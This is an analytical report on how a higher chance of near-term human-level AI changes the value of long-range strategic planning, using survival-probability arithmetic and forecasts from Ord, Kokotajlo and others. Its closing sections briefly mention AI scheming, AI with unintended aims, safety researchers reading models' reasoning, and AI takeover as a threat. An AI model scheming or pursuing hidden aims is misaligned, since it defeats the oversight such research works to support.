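# How a higher chance of human-level AI arriving soon changes the value of long-range planning

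## The question, and what is meant by a plan and by timelines

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, but most have moved their dates closer over the past six years, and some now give roughly even odds that it will arrive before 2028. People who work in AI safety and AI governance want its arrival to go well, and they have limited time to influence it. They can spend that time on research, laws, treaties, training students or warning the public, and they can spend part of it planning which of these to do, in what order, and who should do them. How much planning is worth doing depends on how much time they are likely to have, and people who agree that this time now looks shorter draw opposite conclusions about how much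 to plan.

One conclusion is that people should do now whatever looks most useful on present evidence, and correct course along the way. A grand strategy may take a year to write and longer to win agreement, so if human-level AI could be two or three years off, the strategy may be ready too late to be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed in July 2026, rejects a hard version of this view, the blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

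The opposite conclusion is that little time makes a detailed plan urgent, and at last possible. It is urgent because there may be no second chance to sort out who does what. It is possible because an AI that arrives in 2028 will arrive among companies, governments and machines that a planner can already name. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leans this way: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is hardly something that scattered people can improvise. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Eli Lifland explained why he values concreteness. A worked-out scenario gives other people something definite to disagree with, and it helps those who agree to prioritise their work. (He was talking about a forecast, though, so his remark supports detail more than it supports putting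 anyone in charge.)

### Horizon, detail and direction

The phrase "long-range strategic planning" combines a long horizon, a lot of detail, and direction from the top, but a plan can easily have one of these without the others. Founding a research field has a long horizon and needs very little detail. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and nobody in 2016 could have specified which governments would want them. A laboratory's instructions for the first day after someone steals its model run to pages of detail but have a horizon of hours. A rule such as "Nobody trains a model larger than this" needs an authority behind it, but takes only one sentence to state.

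A higher chance of early arrival may affect these properties of a plan differently. It lowers the value of a long horizon, because more of the slow work will come too late. It may raise the value of detail, because the near future is easier to describe. Its effect on the value of direction from the top is less clear, since central coordination takes time to set up but a short deadline also makes clashing efforts more harmful. So someone can consistently want shorter horizons and more detailed plans. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from treating a point about one property as if it settled the others.

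In this report, a *detailed plan* is one that names actors, steps and their order in advance, and is meant to direct many people's work. *Best-guess action* is doing what looks best on present evidence, without first settling the wider strategy. Either can cover a short or a long period. A detailed plan may cover six months or thirty years, and a student who starts a doctorate because it seems the best option is acting on a best guess, even though the result will take years.

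### Timelines as a distribution

Here, *timelines* means a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. For someone deciding what to work on, the most useful way to read this distribution is as a *survival probability* S(t), the probability that the AI has not arrived by t years from now. S(0) is 1, assuming the AI is not already here, and S(t) can only fall as t increases. If work started now has a *payoff lag* of t years, meaning that it takes t years to have an effect, then S(t) is the probability that the effect comes before the AI does.

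Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives enough numbers to draw two such curves. One is for Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect human-level AI soon, and the other is for Ord himself. The table counts years from early 2026.

| S(t) has fallen to | Kokotajlo: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ord: transformative AI |
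|---|---|---|
| 90% | after 1 year | after 3 years |
| 50% | after about 4 years (2030) | after about 12 years (2038) |
| 10% | after about 25 years (beyond 2050) | after 100 years |

Ord also puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5, so S(5) on his curve is about 80%. He thinks a book that takes five years to produce its benefits would keep that same share of its value.

The two columns describe different events. Ord uses *transformative AI* to mean, loosely, AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that threshold because he wants to know the date by which plans must have had their effect, and he thinks earlier plans stop making sense once civilisation has been transformed. A system could match top experts at nearly everything some time before it had changed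 the world that much. So part of the eight-year gap between the medians comes from the different definitions, but we can't tell from the figures how large that part is.

### Why one year misleads

Kokotajlo's most likely single year for arrival is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His distribution rises steeply and then declines over decades, which puts the median at 2030 and the 90th percentile past 2050. Neither 2028 nor 2030 alone conveys that spread. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo said "four years", nearly everyone would hear "between three and five", even though he gives a 10% chance to the coming year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away.

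Ord also divides the same distribution by US presidential term: 28% in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. (He refers to transformative AI here, but Kokotajlo drew the curve for expert-level AI, so the percentages apply to that.) The survival probability S is therefore 72% in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be wrong about two times in three. They would be unprepared if expert-level AI arrived in the present term (28%), and would have nothing under way that could use the extra years if it arrived after the next term (37%).

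The same figures show how to interpret a year that passes without human-level AI. Suppose it has not arrived by January 2029 and nobody has learned anything else relevant. Kokotajlo's chance for the next term would then be 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%, up from 35% today. Its failure to arrive in 2028 would therefore be no reason for him to drop the subject, but the public may well take it as one, as the history of *AI 2027* suggests. In that scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord expects people to dismiss them anyway if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, since so many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

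He also suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long timelines is between people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. "It could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten to twenty years than a few" are both true on his own distribution, although they sound like opposing positions.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The early-2026 numbers are already old for some of these forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for an *Automated Coder*, an AI for which a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August it moved again, to November 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates, all on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically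 feasible:

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model, and their 10% dates fall within half a year of one another. Their 90% dates are forty years apart.

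METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, then released a report after spending 11 weeks going through internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it), and guessed that roughly 80% of the current speed-up came from AI doing the research. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. In their update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will likely arrive in 2027. A company with AI at roughly this level would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

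The authors admit they wrote in a hurry. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and that the measured doubling applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure. Ramez Naam develops this second criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's own figures grew much more slowly from June to October than the short forecasts require. The METR finding and Naam's could both be right if AI is improving quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on the rest. In that case the November dates are probably too early for anything as broad as "all white-collar work".

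In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, and equally bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

Other forecasters appear to expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the experts' median year for AGI was 2050. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. According to the institute's June 2026 account, the 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave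 an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though combining medians this way is imprecise.

The panel may be predicting AGI too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Underestimating progress on the next benchmark is an error in the same direction as predicting AGI too late, though the first doesn't establish the second.

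In early 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By late July, Metaculus's question list showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028, about four years earlier, for a "weakly general" one.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spreads his forecast over a wider range of dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do them. That delay matters as much as the arrival date to a planner who cares about unemployment, but it may not matter at all to one who fears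 an AI takeover. In July, before the METR report, Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

The AI Futures numbers are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so they need to be corrected before anyone uses them as S(t). If the chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 40%. Bringing about a slowdown is also one aim of many plans.

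### Which later dates lost the probability

Probabilities sum to one, so when a forecaster adds to the near years, some later years must lose. To say that early arrival has become more likely is to give half of the change. Take Kokotajlo's figures by presidential term and add 18 points to the present one. The points can come from several places:

| Where the 18 points come from | Present term | Next term | Term after | Later | S in January 2033 |
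|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| The next term | 46% | 17% | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| All later dates, in proportion | 46% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Dates after January 2037 | 46% | 35% | 13% | 6% | 19% |

In all three cases, the chance that work paying off in January 2029 will be in time drops from 72% to 54%. For work that pays off in January 2033, the effect depends on where the points came from. If they came from the next term, the work loses nothing, because it would have been late in those scenarios anyway. If they came from the far tail, its chance of being in time halves.

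Which of these happens depends on why the forecaster changed their mind. Evidence that an existing trend is running fast mostly moves probability from years like 2030 to years like 2027. Evidence that AI needs no further breakthrough removes a reason for expecting it after 2040, and so moves probability out of the tail. In practice a single piece of news may do both. Answering a reader's question about their model, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that signs of delay would spread probability over many more years, because growth in computing power and human research labour slows further into the future, while signs of speed would probably leave them a little more confident. That suggests that evidence for early dates takes some probability from the tail as well as from nearby years. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in November, but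 a median cannot show whether the tail, which ran to 2070 in his August forecast for the Automated Coder, has shrunk too.

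## How a nearer deadline lowers the value of slow work

Suppose a project would do an amount of good V if it took effect in time, and its payoff lag is T years. If it does no good at all once the AI has arrived, its expected value today is

V × S(T)

where S(T) is the probability that the AI has not arrived after T years. With S(5) at 80%, a project that takes five years keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. If forecasts change and S(5) drops to 40%, the project loses half of that, although nothing about the project itself is different.

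The lag lasts from the start of the work until the work has its effect, which may be long after it is finished. For a strategic plan, the lag includes writing the plan, getting agreement to it, carrying out the steps and waiting for them to work. A treaty strategy that takes one year to write, two to negotiate and two more to bring into force has a lag of five years.

Few things become completely useless on the day the AI arrives, so the formula needs a *residual share* r, the fraction of V that the project keeps if it comes too late. With probability S(T) the project is worth V, and with probability 1 − S(T) it is worth rV, which adds up to

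V × [S(T) + r(1 − S(T))]

Suppose there is a 40% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by the time a project pays off (S(T) = 40%). A project that would be worthless if AI arrived first (r = 0) keeps 40% of its expected value, and one that would retain half its value (r = 0.5) keeps 70%. If the project would retain all its value (r = 1), the deadline makes no difference.

The right r depends on which arrival the curve describes. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030. A book on governing AI would still be useful after software companies stopped needing programmers, so its r for that event is high. Treating the event as the book's deadline would wrongly leave a book that takes five years with less than a tenth of its value. If the curve instead describes the arrival of AI that could take over the world, r is probably close to zero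 for most work meant to prevent a takeover.

### When the slow project still wins

A slow project beats a quick one when V(slow) × S(T slow) is larger than V(quick) × S(T quick). Rearranged, that is

V(slow) / V(quick) > S(T quick) / S(T slow)

The right-hand side is how many times as good as the fast project the slow one must be to be worth choosing. The values below are for lags of five years and one year. They use illustrative survival probabilities and the same r for both projects.

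| Illustration | S(1) | S(5) | Bar if r = 0 | Bar if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probably distant | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Arrival probably near | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With r = 0, even a change of forecast as drastic as moving from the distant curve to the near one reverses the choice only when the slow project is between 1.2 and 2.1 times as good as the quick one. Above that range the slow project is the better choice on both curves, and below it the quick one is.

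Durability can matter as much as speed. On the near curve, a five-year project with r = 0.5 keeps 70% of its value, while a one-year project with r = 0 keeps 85%. To match the fast project, the slow one again needs an undiscounted value only 1.2 times as high, even though it has a 40% chance of finishing in time.

The bar also depends only on the years between the two payoffs. AI that arrives in the first year ruins the one-year project and the five-year project alike, so that possibility lowers the value of both and leaves their ratio alone. This means that a higher chance of early arrival doesn't always favour the quicker project. Take Kokotajlo's figures by presidential term again, with 18 points added to the present term, and compare work that pays off in January 2029 with work that pays off in January 2033:

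| Where the 18 points come from | S in January 2029 | S in January 2033 | Bar for the slower project |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 72% | 37% | 1.9 |
| The next term | 54% | 37% | 1.5 |
| All later dates, in proportion | 54% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Dates after January 2037 | 54% | 19% | 2.8 |

If the points come from the next term, the slower project becomes *more* attractive relative to the quicker one, because the change hurts only the quicker one. It takes evidence that thins the far tail to raise the bar for the slower project. (Both still lose ground, or at best hold it, against anything that pays off this month.)

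### A book, a doctorate and an organisation

Ord applied this reasoning to himself in his essay for Forethought. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects), he believed there was no time to write another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to reach enough readers, counting planning, getting a contract, writing, waiting for the publisher, and a year or more for people to read it. With a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, a new book would still keep 80% of its value, and he now thinks he gave the argument about lack of time too much weight. On Kokotajlo's curve for expert-level AI, S is down to 50% after four years, so with r = 0 the same book would keep somewhat less than half of its value.

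Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. In his guess, he accounts for both the risk of being late and the extra value of working while few others do.

Nobody has checked that estimate against actual careers, and it depends on Ord's own timelines. On his curve, S falls from 80% at five years to a little under 60% at ten, if we interpolate linearly between the points he gives. An option that takes five to ten years to pay off therefore has to be about 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as one that pays off at once. On Kokotajlo's curve, S is 24% in January 2037, so a ten-year option has to be about four times as good, and far fewer options would pass.

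In his July interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allowed for a steeper discount. He said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He thinks that instead of making this comparison, people imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete overnight. In his view, feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was bad in expectation.

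The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on whether the factor of 10 is real. Ord's strongest example is Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. He founded it with Will MacAskill in 2009, and 17 years later it has more than 10,000 members. Another example is his book *The Precipice*, which he hesitated to write because AGI might be too close. People who work on the largest risks now tell him that it inspired them. Both projects succeeded, though, and an estimate of V has to average in the organisations that folded and the books that few people read. V is much easier to overestimate by a factor of five than S(5) is, and someone who starts a ten-year project may not discover the mistake for most of those ten years.

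A first-year university student's post, *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, shows how much the choice between fast and slow work can depend on V. Using openly made-up numbers, the student compares sprinting into AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations. If AI comes soon, the sprint achieves 5 units of impact and the slow path 0. If it takes longer, the sprint achieves 2 and the slow path 50. At even odds, the slow path has an expected impact of 25 and the sprint 3.5, and the sprint is better only if the student is more than about 91% sure that AI is coming soon. If the 50 is reduced to 10, which is still five times what the sprint achieves in that case, that threshold falls to about 62%.

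Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which helps people do good with their careers, did the calculation with a real forecast in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). The forecast, from Metaculus, gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the question's definition. AGI having already arrived was plainly no reason to avoid a doctorate, so he divided 41 by the remaining 91 and got 45%. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay has to multiply a person's impact by a bit more than two to be worthwhile.

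Lawsen thought even this undervalued the doctorate. Work done after AGI is probably worth something, especially on Metaculus's definition of AGI, which would put r above zero. Doctoral students also do research during the six years. Lawsen compares a doctorate to a junior research job and points to Collin Burns, who produced a notable paper in only his second year.

When a project pays off along the way, each year's output should get its own survival probability, S. Suppose S falls from 0.85 after one year to 0.72, 0.60, 0.49 and finally 0.40 after five. A project that delivers everything at the end keeps 40% of its value, while one that delivers a fifth each year keeps 61%. This gives planners a reason to break a long programme into separately useful parts where the work allows.

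Tristan Cook, replying to Lawsen, objected that timelines should still change how *many* people take doctorates. If AGI looks closer, people should have to clear a higher bar of personal fit to start one, and Cook wanted the community to have some idea of how many should. Lawsen doubted that it usually makes sense to allocate talent by deciding centrally what share of people should do what. But even without a central decision, fewer people would start doctorates if everyone applied the higher bar to their own options.

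### Why early work can be worth more

The formula also assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens, as long as it pays off before the AI arrives. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected to this assumption in Lawsen's calculation. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived, so he thought a year of work in 2023 might be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later.

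In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that our nearsightedness about distant threats is a reason to leave work until later, and that four other effects are reasons to do some of it early. A nearer deadline affects each of the four differently.

**Growth** is the use of labour or money now to have more of it later. Ord's examples are investing, raising funds and building a movement, and he thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. A near deadline weakens this effect most, because growth compounds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community, the source of much of AI safety's money and staff, has historically grown 10–25% a year. At 25%, a community becomes about 265 times as large in 25 years, but only three times as large in five years and 1.6 times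 in two. At 10%, it becomes about 11, 1.6 and 1.2 times as large over the same periods.

If a resource grows at rate g a year and has no value after human-level AI arrives, letting it grow for another year is better than spending it now when (1 + g)(1 − h) is greater than 1, where h is the chance of arrival during that year. Ord's curve implies an average h of about 4% a year over the next five years, so waiting is better even at 10% growth. On Kokotajlo's curve, h averages about 18% a year between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. Spending now is then better than waiting for 10% growth (1.10 × 0.82 = 0.90) and about as good as waiting for 25% growth.

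**Self-improvement** covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management, political influence or a better-run organisation. These gains are worth more when there are more years left to use them. Suppose a year of training makes someone 20% more productive. Over 25 years, including the training year, they do the equivalent of 28.8 years' work instead of 25. Over five years they do 4.8 instead of 5, so the training takes away more work than it adds. It breaks even at six years. A one-month course with the same effect breaks even after six months, so a near deadline is more a reason to shorten training than to stop it.

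Ord would also put some movement building under this heading. A movement grows quickly only until it has recruited the people who are easiest to reach. His example is an organisation whose fundraising rises from $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year and then stays there. If the rise takes one year and the deadline is four years away, the organisation still has three years at the higher level.

**Course setting** means finding a better direction for everyone's work and switching to it. Ord imagined a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. Ten people on the wrong course could waste 250 person-years of work if the deadline is 25 years away, but only 20 if it is two years away. A month spent choosing a direction therefore gains less in absolute terms when the deadline is nearer. But a wrong course still wastes the same share of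 the remaining work, and a near deadline leaves less time to notice the mistake and correct it. This favours spending a few weeks on course setting at the start rather than a year.

**Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and hiring ten times as many builders won't change that. Todd similarly argued that 100 people doing AI safety research for one year will achieve much less than ten people doing it for ten years. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

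A nearer deadline makes it more urgent to start a long sequence of stages that might still finish in time, because there is less room for delay. It also makes more sequences too long to be worth starting. For example, a sequence of five one-year stages takes five years however many people join, and if S(5) is 10%, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

In 2014 Ord advised people to put more effort over the next decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He based this advice on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away. The median among a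 subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050, about 35 years away.

Ord's median is now 2038, which leaves 12 years, and the decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024. Even on his timelines, the 2014 essay is no longer a good argument for putting groundwork first, and on Kokotajlo's it is a much worse one. Part of the essay's reasoning doesn't depend on the dates, though. Money, advocates and political influence can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter most, so they lose less value than specialised work if the planner has misjudged the problem, although they can still arrive too late.

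### The strategies that lose most

Forethought compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and names several strategies that are worth much less in the 2027 world:

- **Outreach to school and university students.** A 17-year-old who hears about AI safety in 2026 will be 18 at the end of 2027, and 26 at the end of 2035.
- **Support for candidates for state office or junior national office.** Much of the value comes from the more powerful posts that they may hold later, and few politicians rise that far in a year.
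- **Building a community of AI safety researchers and institutions in China.** This would probably take a long time, and China's attitude to safety is also more likely to matter if AI arrives late, because Chinese developers would have had longer to catch up.

Forethought presents its analysis as a rough research note and does not quantify these losses. The simple formula treats V as fixed, but in the China example V is larger in the worlds where AI comes late. Since those are also the worlds where the work is finished in time, multiplying S(T) by the average V across all worlds would undervalue it. V has to be the value of the work *given* that the AI has not arrived by year T.

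How much a person should care about these losses depends on what else they could do. In Qureshi (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, Todd contrasts a fresh graduate with a senior government official. The official may be able to influence policy this year, so a quick project has a high V for her and a slow one has to be very good to compete. The graduate gives up less by training. But Todd also says that people with no background in AI can move into policy, communications or operations work on its risks within a couple of months. If so, many graduates have better quick options than they think, and a long apprenticeship has to be very good to be worth their time too.

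People also can't simply set slow work aside and return to it if AI turns out to be late. As Forethought notes, some work that would help if AI arrives late loses value if postponed. A student who first hears of the subject in 2033, once it is clear that AI is late, will have two years to become useful by 2035, while a student recruited in 2026 would have had nine.

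## Why an early arrival is easier to plan for in detail

A deadline two years away rules out many slow projects, but it also leaves planners less to guess about. It eases the problem Ord calls *nearsightedness*, which is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. His 2014 essay describes someone who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that a different risk mattered more, or a different part of the AI problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work without her, or that she should have gone into policy. Ord doesn't blame her for not foreseeing this, but he thinks she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

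In 2014 that was a reason to leave specialised work until the danger was close. If the danger is already close, it is a reason to work on specifics now. A short timeline helps plans more than single research projects, because a detailed plan contains many guesses about the future, and one wrong guess can spoil the rest.

### What changes between 2028 and 2035

In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. If it arrives in 2028, he expects the world to be broadly like today's, probably with the same American president, major players and main technologies. He would bet on a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which one company recklessly gets AI to improve itself.

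By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and nobody knows who will hold power. Nine years before Ord wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer design they run on existed, so the core technology could change again by then. A financial bubble may have burst and brought down today's leading companies. China will have had 13 years under American export controls to build its own chip industry, and it may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be in double digits, and public feeling about AI could be strong enough to allow laws that no politician would support now. Ord adds that people who warn about AI may have lost their influence after so many years without the transformation they talked about.

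He therefore recommends less enthusiasm, when planning for a late arrival, for approaches that depend on the specifics of today's world, and more openness to ones that couldn't work in it. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. A plan that relies on the goodwill of one senior official may be good for 2028, but the official will probably have left by 2035.

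Forethought describes scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the current US front-runners very likely builds it, few industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. China has a substantial chance of leading by 2035, and by 2045 it is about as likely to lead as the United States. Forethought concludes that detailed plans for reducing risk with "shovel-ready techniques", which people could apply now, look most valuable if AI arrives early.

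That conclusion is one line in a list of examples, with no estimate to support it, but it follows fairly naturally from the scenarios. Anyone preparing for an arrival in 2027 has to use existing techniques, because there is no time to invent and test others. By 2045, the techniques of 2026 would be almost twenty years out of date.

Counting in calendar years somewhat overstates the advantage of early arrival. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, AI capabilities rise rapidly once AI research is automated, so the last few months could bring more technical change than the previous few years. Early arrival makes the conditions around AI predictable, such as who holds which office, where the chip factories are, and what the law says. It helps much less with predicting the AI systems themselves, and a plan that depends on how a particular model behaves may be out of date within a few months.

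### The price of detail

Each assumption in a plan is one more thing that can turn out false. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each is 95% likely, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Those two probabilities fit Ord's two dates quite well. If an assumption such as "Taiwan still supplies most of the best chips" has a 2.5% chance of failing in any given year, it is 95% likely to hold for the two years to 2028 and 80% likely for the nine years to 2035.

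| Number of independent assumptions | All hold, if each is 95% likely | All hold, if each is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |

A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely to hold, has about even odds of all three holding. If each assumption is 95% likely to hold, a plan can depend on thirteen of them with about the same odds.

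The same arithmetic shows when detail is worth adding. Suppose a more specific version of a plan is better by a fraction g if one further assumption is true, and worthless if it is false. If the assumption has probability p, the specific version is worth writing only if p(1 + g) is greater than 1. The detail therefore has to improve the plan by a little over 5% if p is 95%, and by more than 25% if p is 80%. Naming the three companies that a regulator should visit first is probably enough of an improvement at 95%, but may well not be at 80%.

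The table understates the value of detailed plans for two reasons. First, a failed assumption rarely makes a plan worthless. If each failure halves the plan's remaining value, the plan with five assumptions keeps 59% of its value on average when each assumption is 80% likely to hold, and 88% when each is 95% likely. Second, assumptions about the same world tend to hold or fail together. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and each of the five assumptions is 95% likely to hold if arrival is early and 65% likely if it is late. Each is then 80% likely overall, but the chance that all five hold is 44%, compared with 33% if they were independent.

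If a plan has a 77% chance of fitting the world when human-level AI arrives early and a 33% chance when it arrives late, raising the chance of early arrival from 20% to 50% raises the plan's overall chance of fitting from 42% to 55%. But if the plan is finished in time in only half of the early cases, its chance of both fitting the world and being ready rises only from 34% to 36%. If it is ready in fewer than about 42% of early cases, a higher chance of early arrival makes the plan *less* likely to be of use. So the case for planning in detail depends heavily on how quickly someone can write the plan and get people to act on it. A company's security team can do that in weeks, but a treaty takes far longer.

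### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method that uses the advantages of planning for the near future. He had trouble choosing what to fund, because many actions that would help on one view of how AI will develop would do harm on another, and it is hard to tell which view is right when transformative AI may be decades away. His method, *nearcasting*, is to answer strategic questions on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. A nearcaster doesn't have to believe that this will happen.

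Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They can delay deploying a system for six to 24 months for safety without a rival deploying something similar first. He asked what Magma could do to reduce the risk of its AI having unintended aims, and how likely those measures were to work. He planned to ask next what Magma and an imaginary international agency should do with AI that seemed safe, when they couldn't be sure that it was safe or how close others were to building similar systems. He hoped to work back from the answers to what would help today.

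One reason to plan for an early arrival is that people find it easier to picture one company facing one momentous decision than to picture the twentieth slightly risky product release of the year. Another is that if AI does come soon, there will be little time to think then, so thinking done beforehand is worth more. Karnofsky also suggested repeating the exercise periodically as the world changes, to see how the conclusions shift.

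The name "nearcasting" comes from *nowcasting*, and Karnofsky's example of a nowcast was FiveThirtyEight's estimate of who would win an election if it took place today. An election nowcast draws on polls and can eventually be compared with a real result. Nobody will ever see Magma's decision, so nearcasting has no comparable track record and will be slow to get one. Karnofsky accepted much of this. He granted that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later on. But he argued that the evidence of past failure is weaker than people claim, since earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, and that the track record of a whole style of thinking seldom proves much. This is a fair reason not to dismiss nearcasts, but it gives no positive reason to trust one. The skill the method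 needs most is telling the robust features of a scenario from the incidental ones, which is hard to learn without feedback.

Planners have since had some feedback on the 2022 nearcast. In its scenario, companies trained their AI mostly through human approval and disapproval, and people still couldn't say much about what went on inside it. Less than three years later, leading models were writing out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, and safety researchers could read it.

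### A plan for 2027

That readable reasoning is central to Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers didn't intend. Writing in January 2025, he took as his median forecast that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI laboratory, and he asked people who expected it later to give it at least a 10% chance. (The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, which make 2027 the likely year for something a little stronger, suggest that this was a sensible premise.)

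He complained that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. He found the existing lists of measures, including Karnofsky's, inadequate given the stakes, though he acknowledged that they were not meant as full plans. He thought models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible", and he wanted the companies to publish their plans so that governments, academics and others could criticise them. To make the problem concrete, he imagined a laboratory that promises to carry out his plan but will accept a delay of at most three months.

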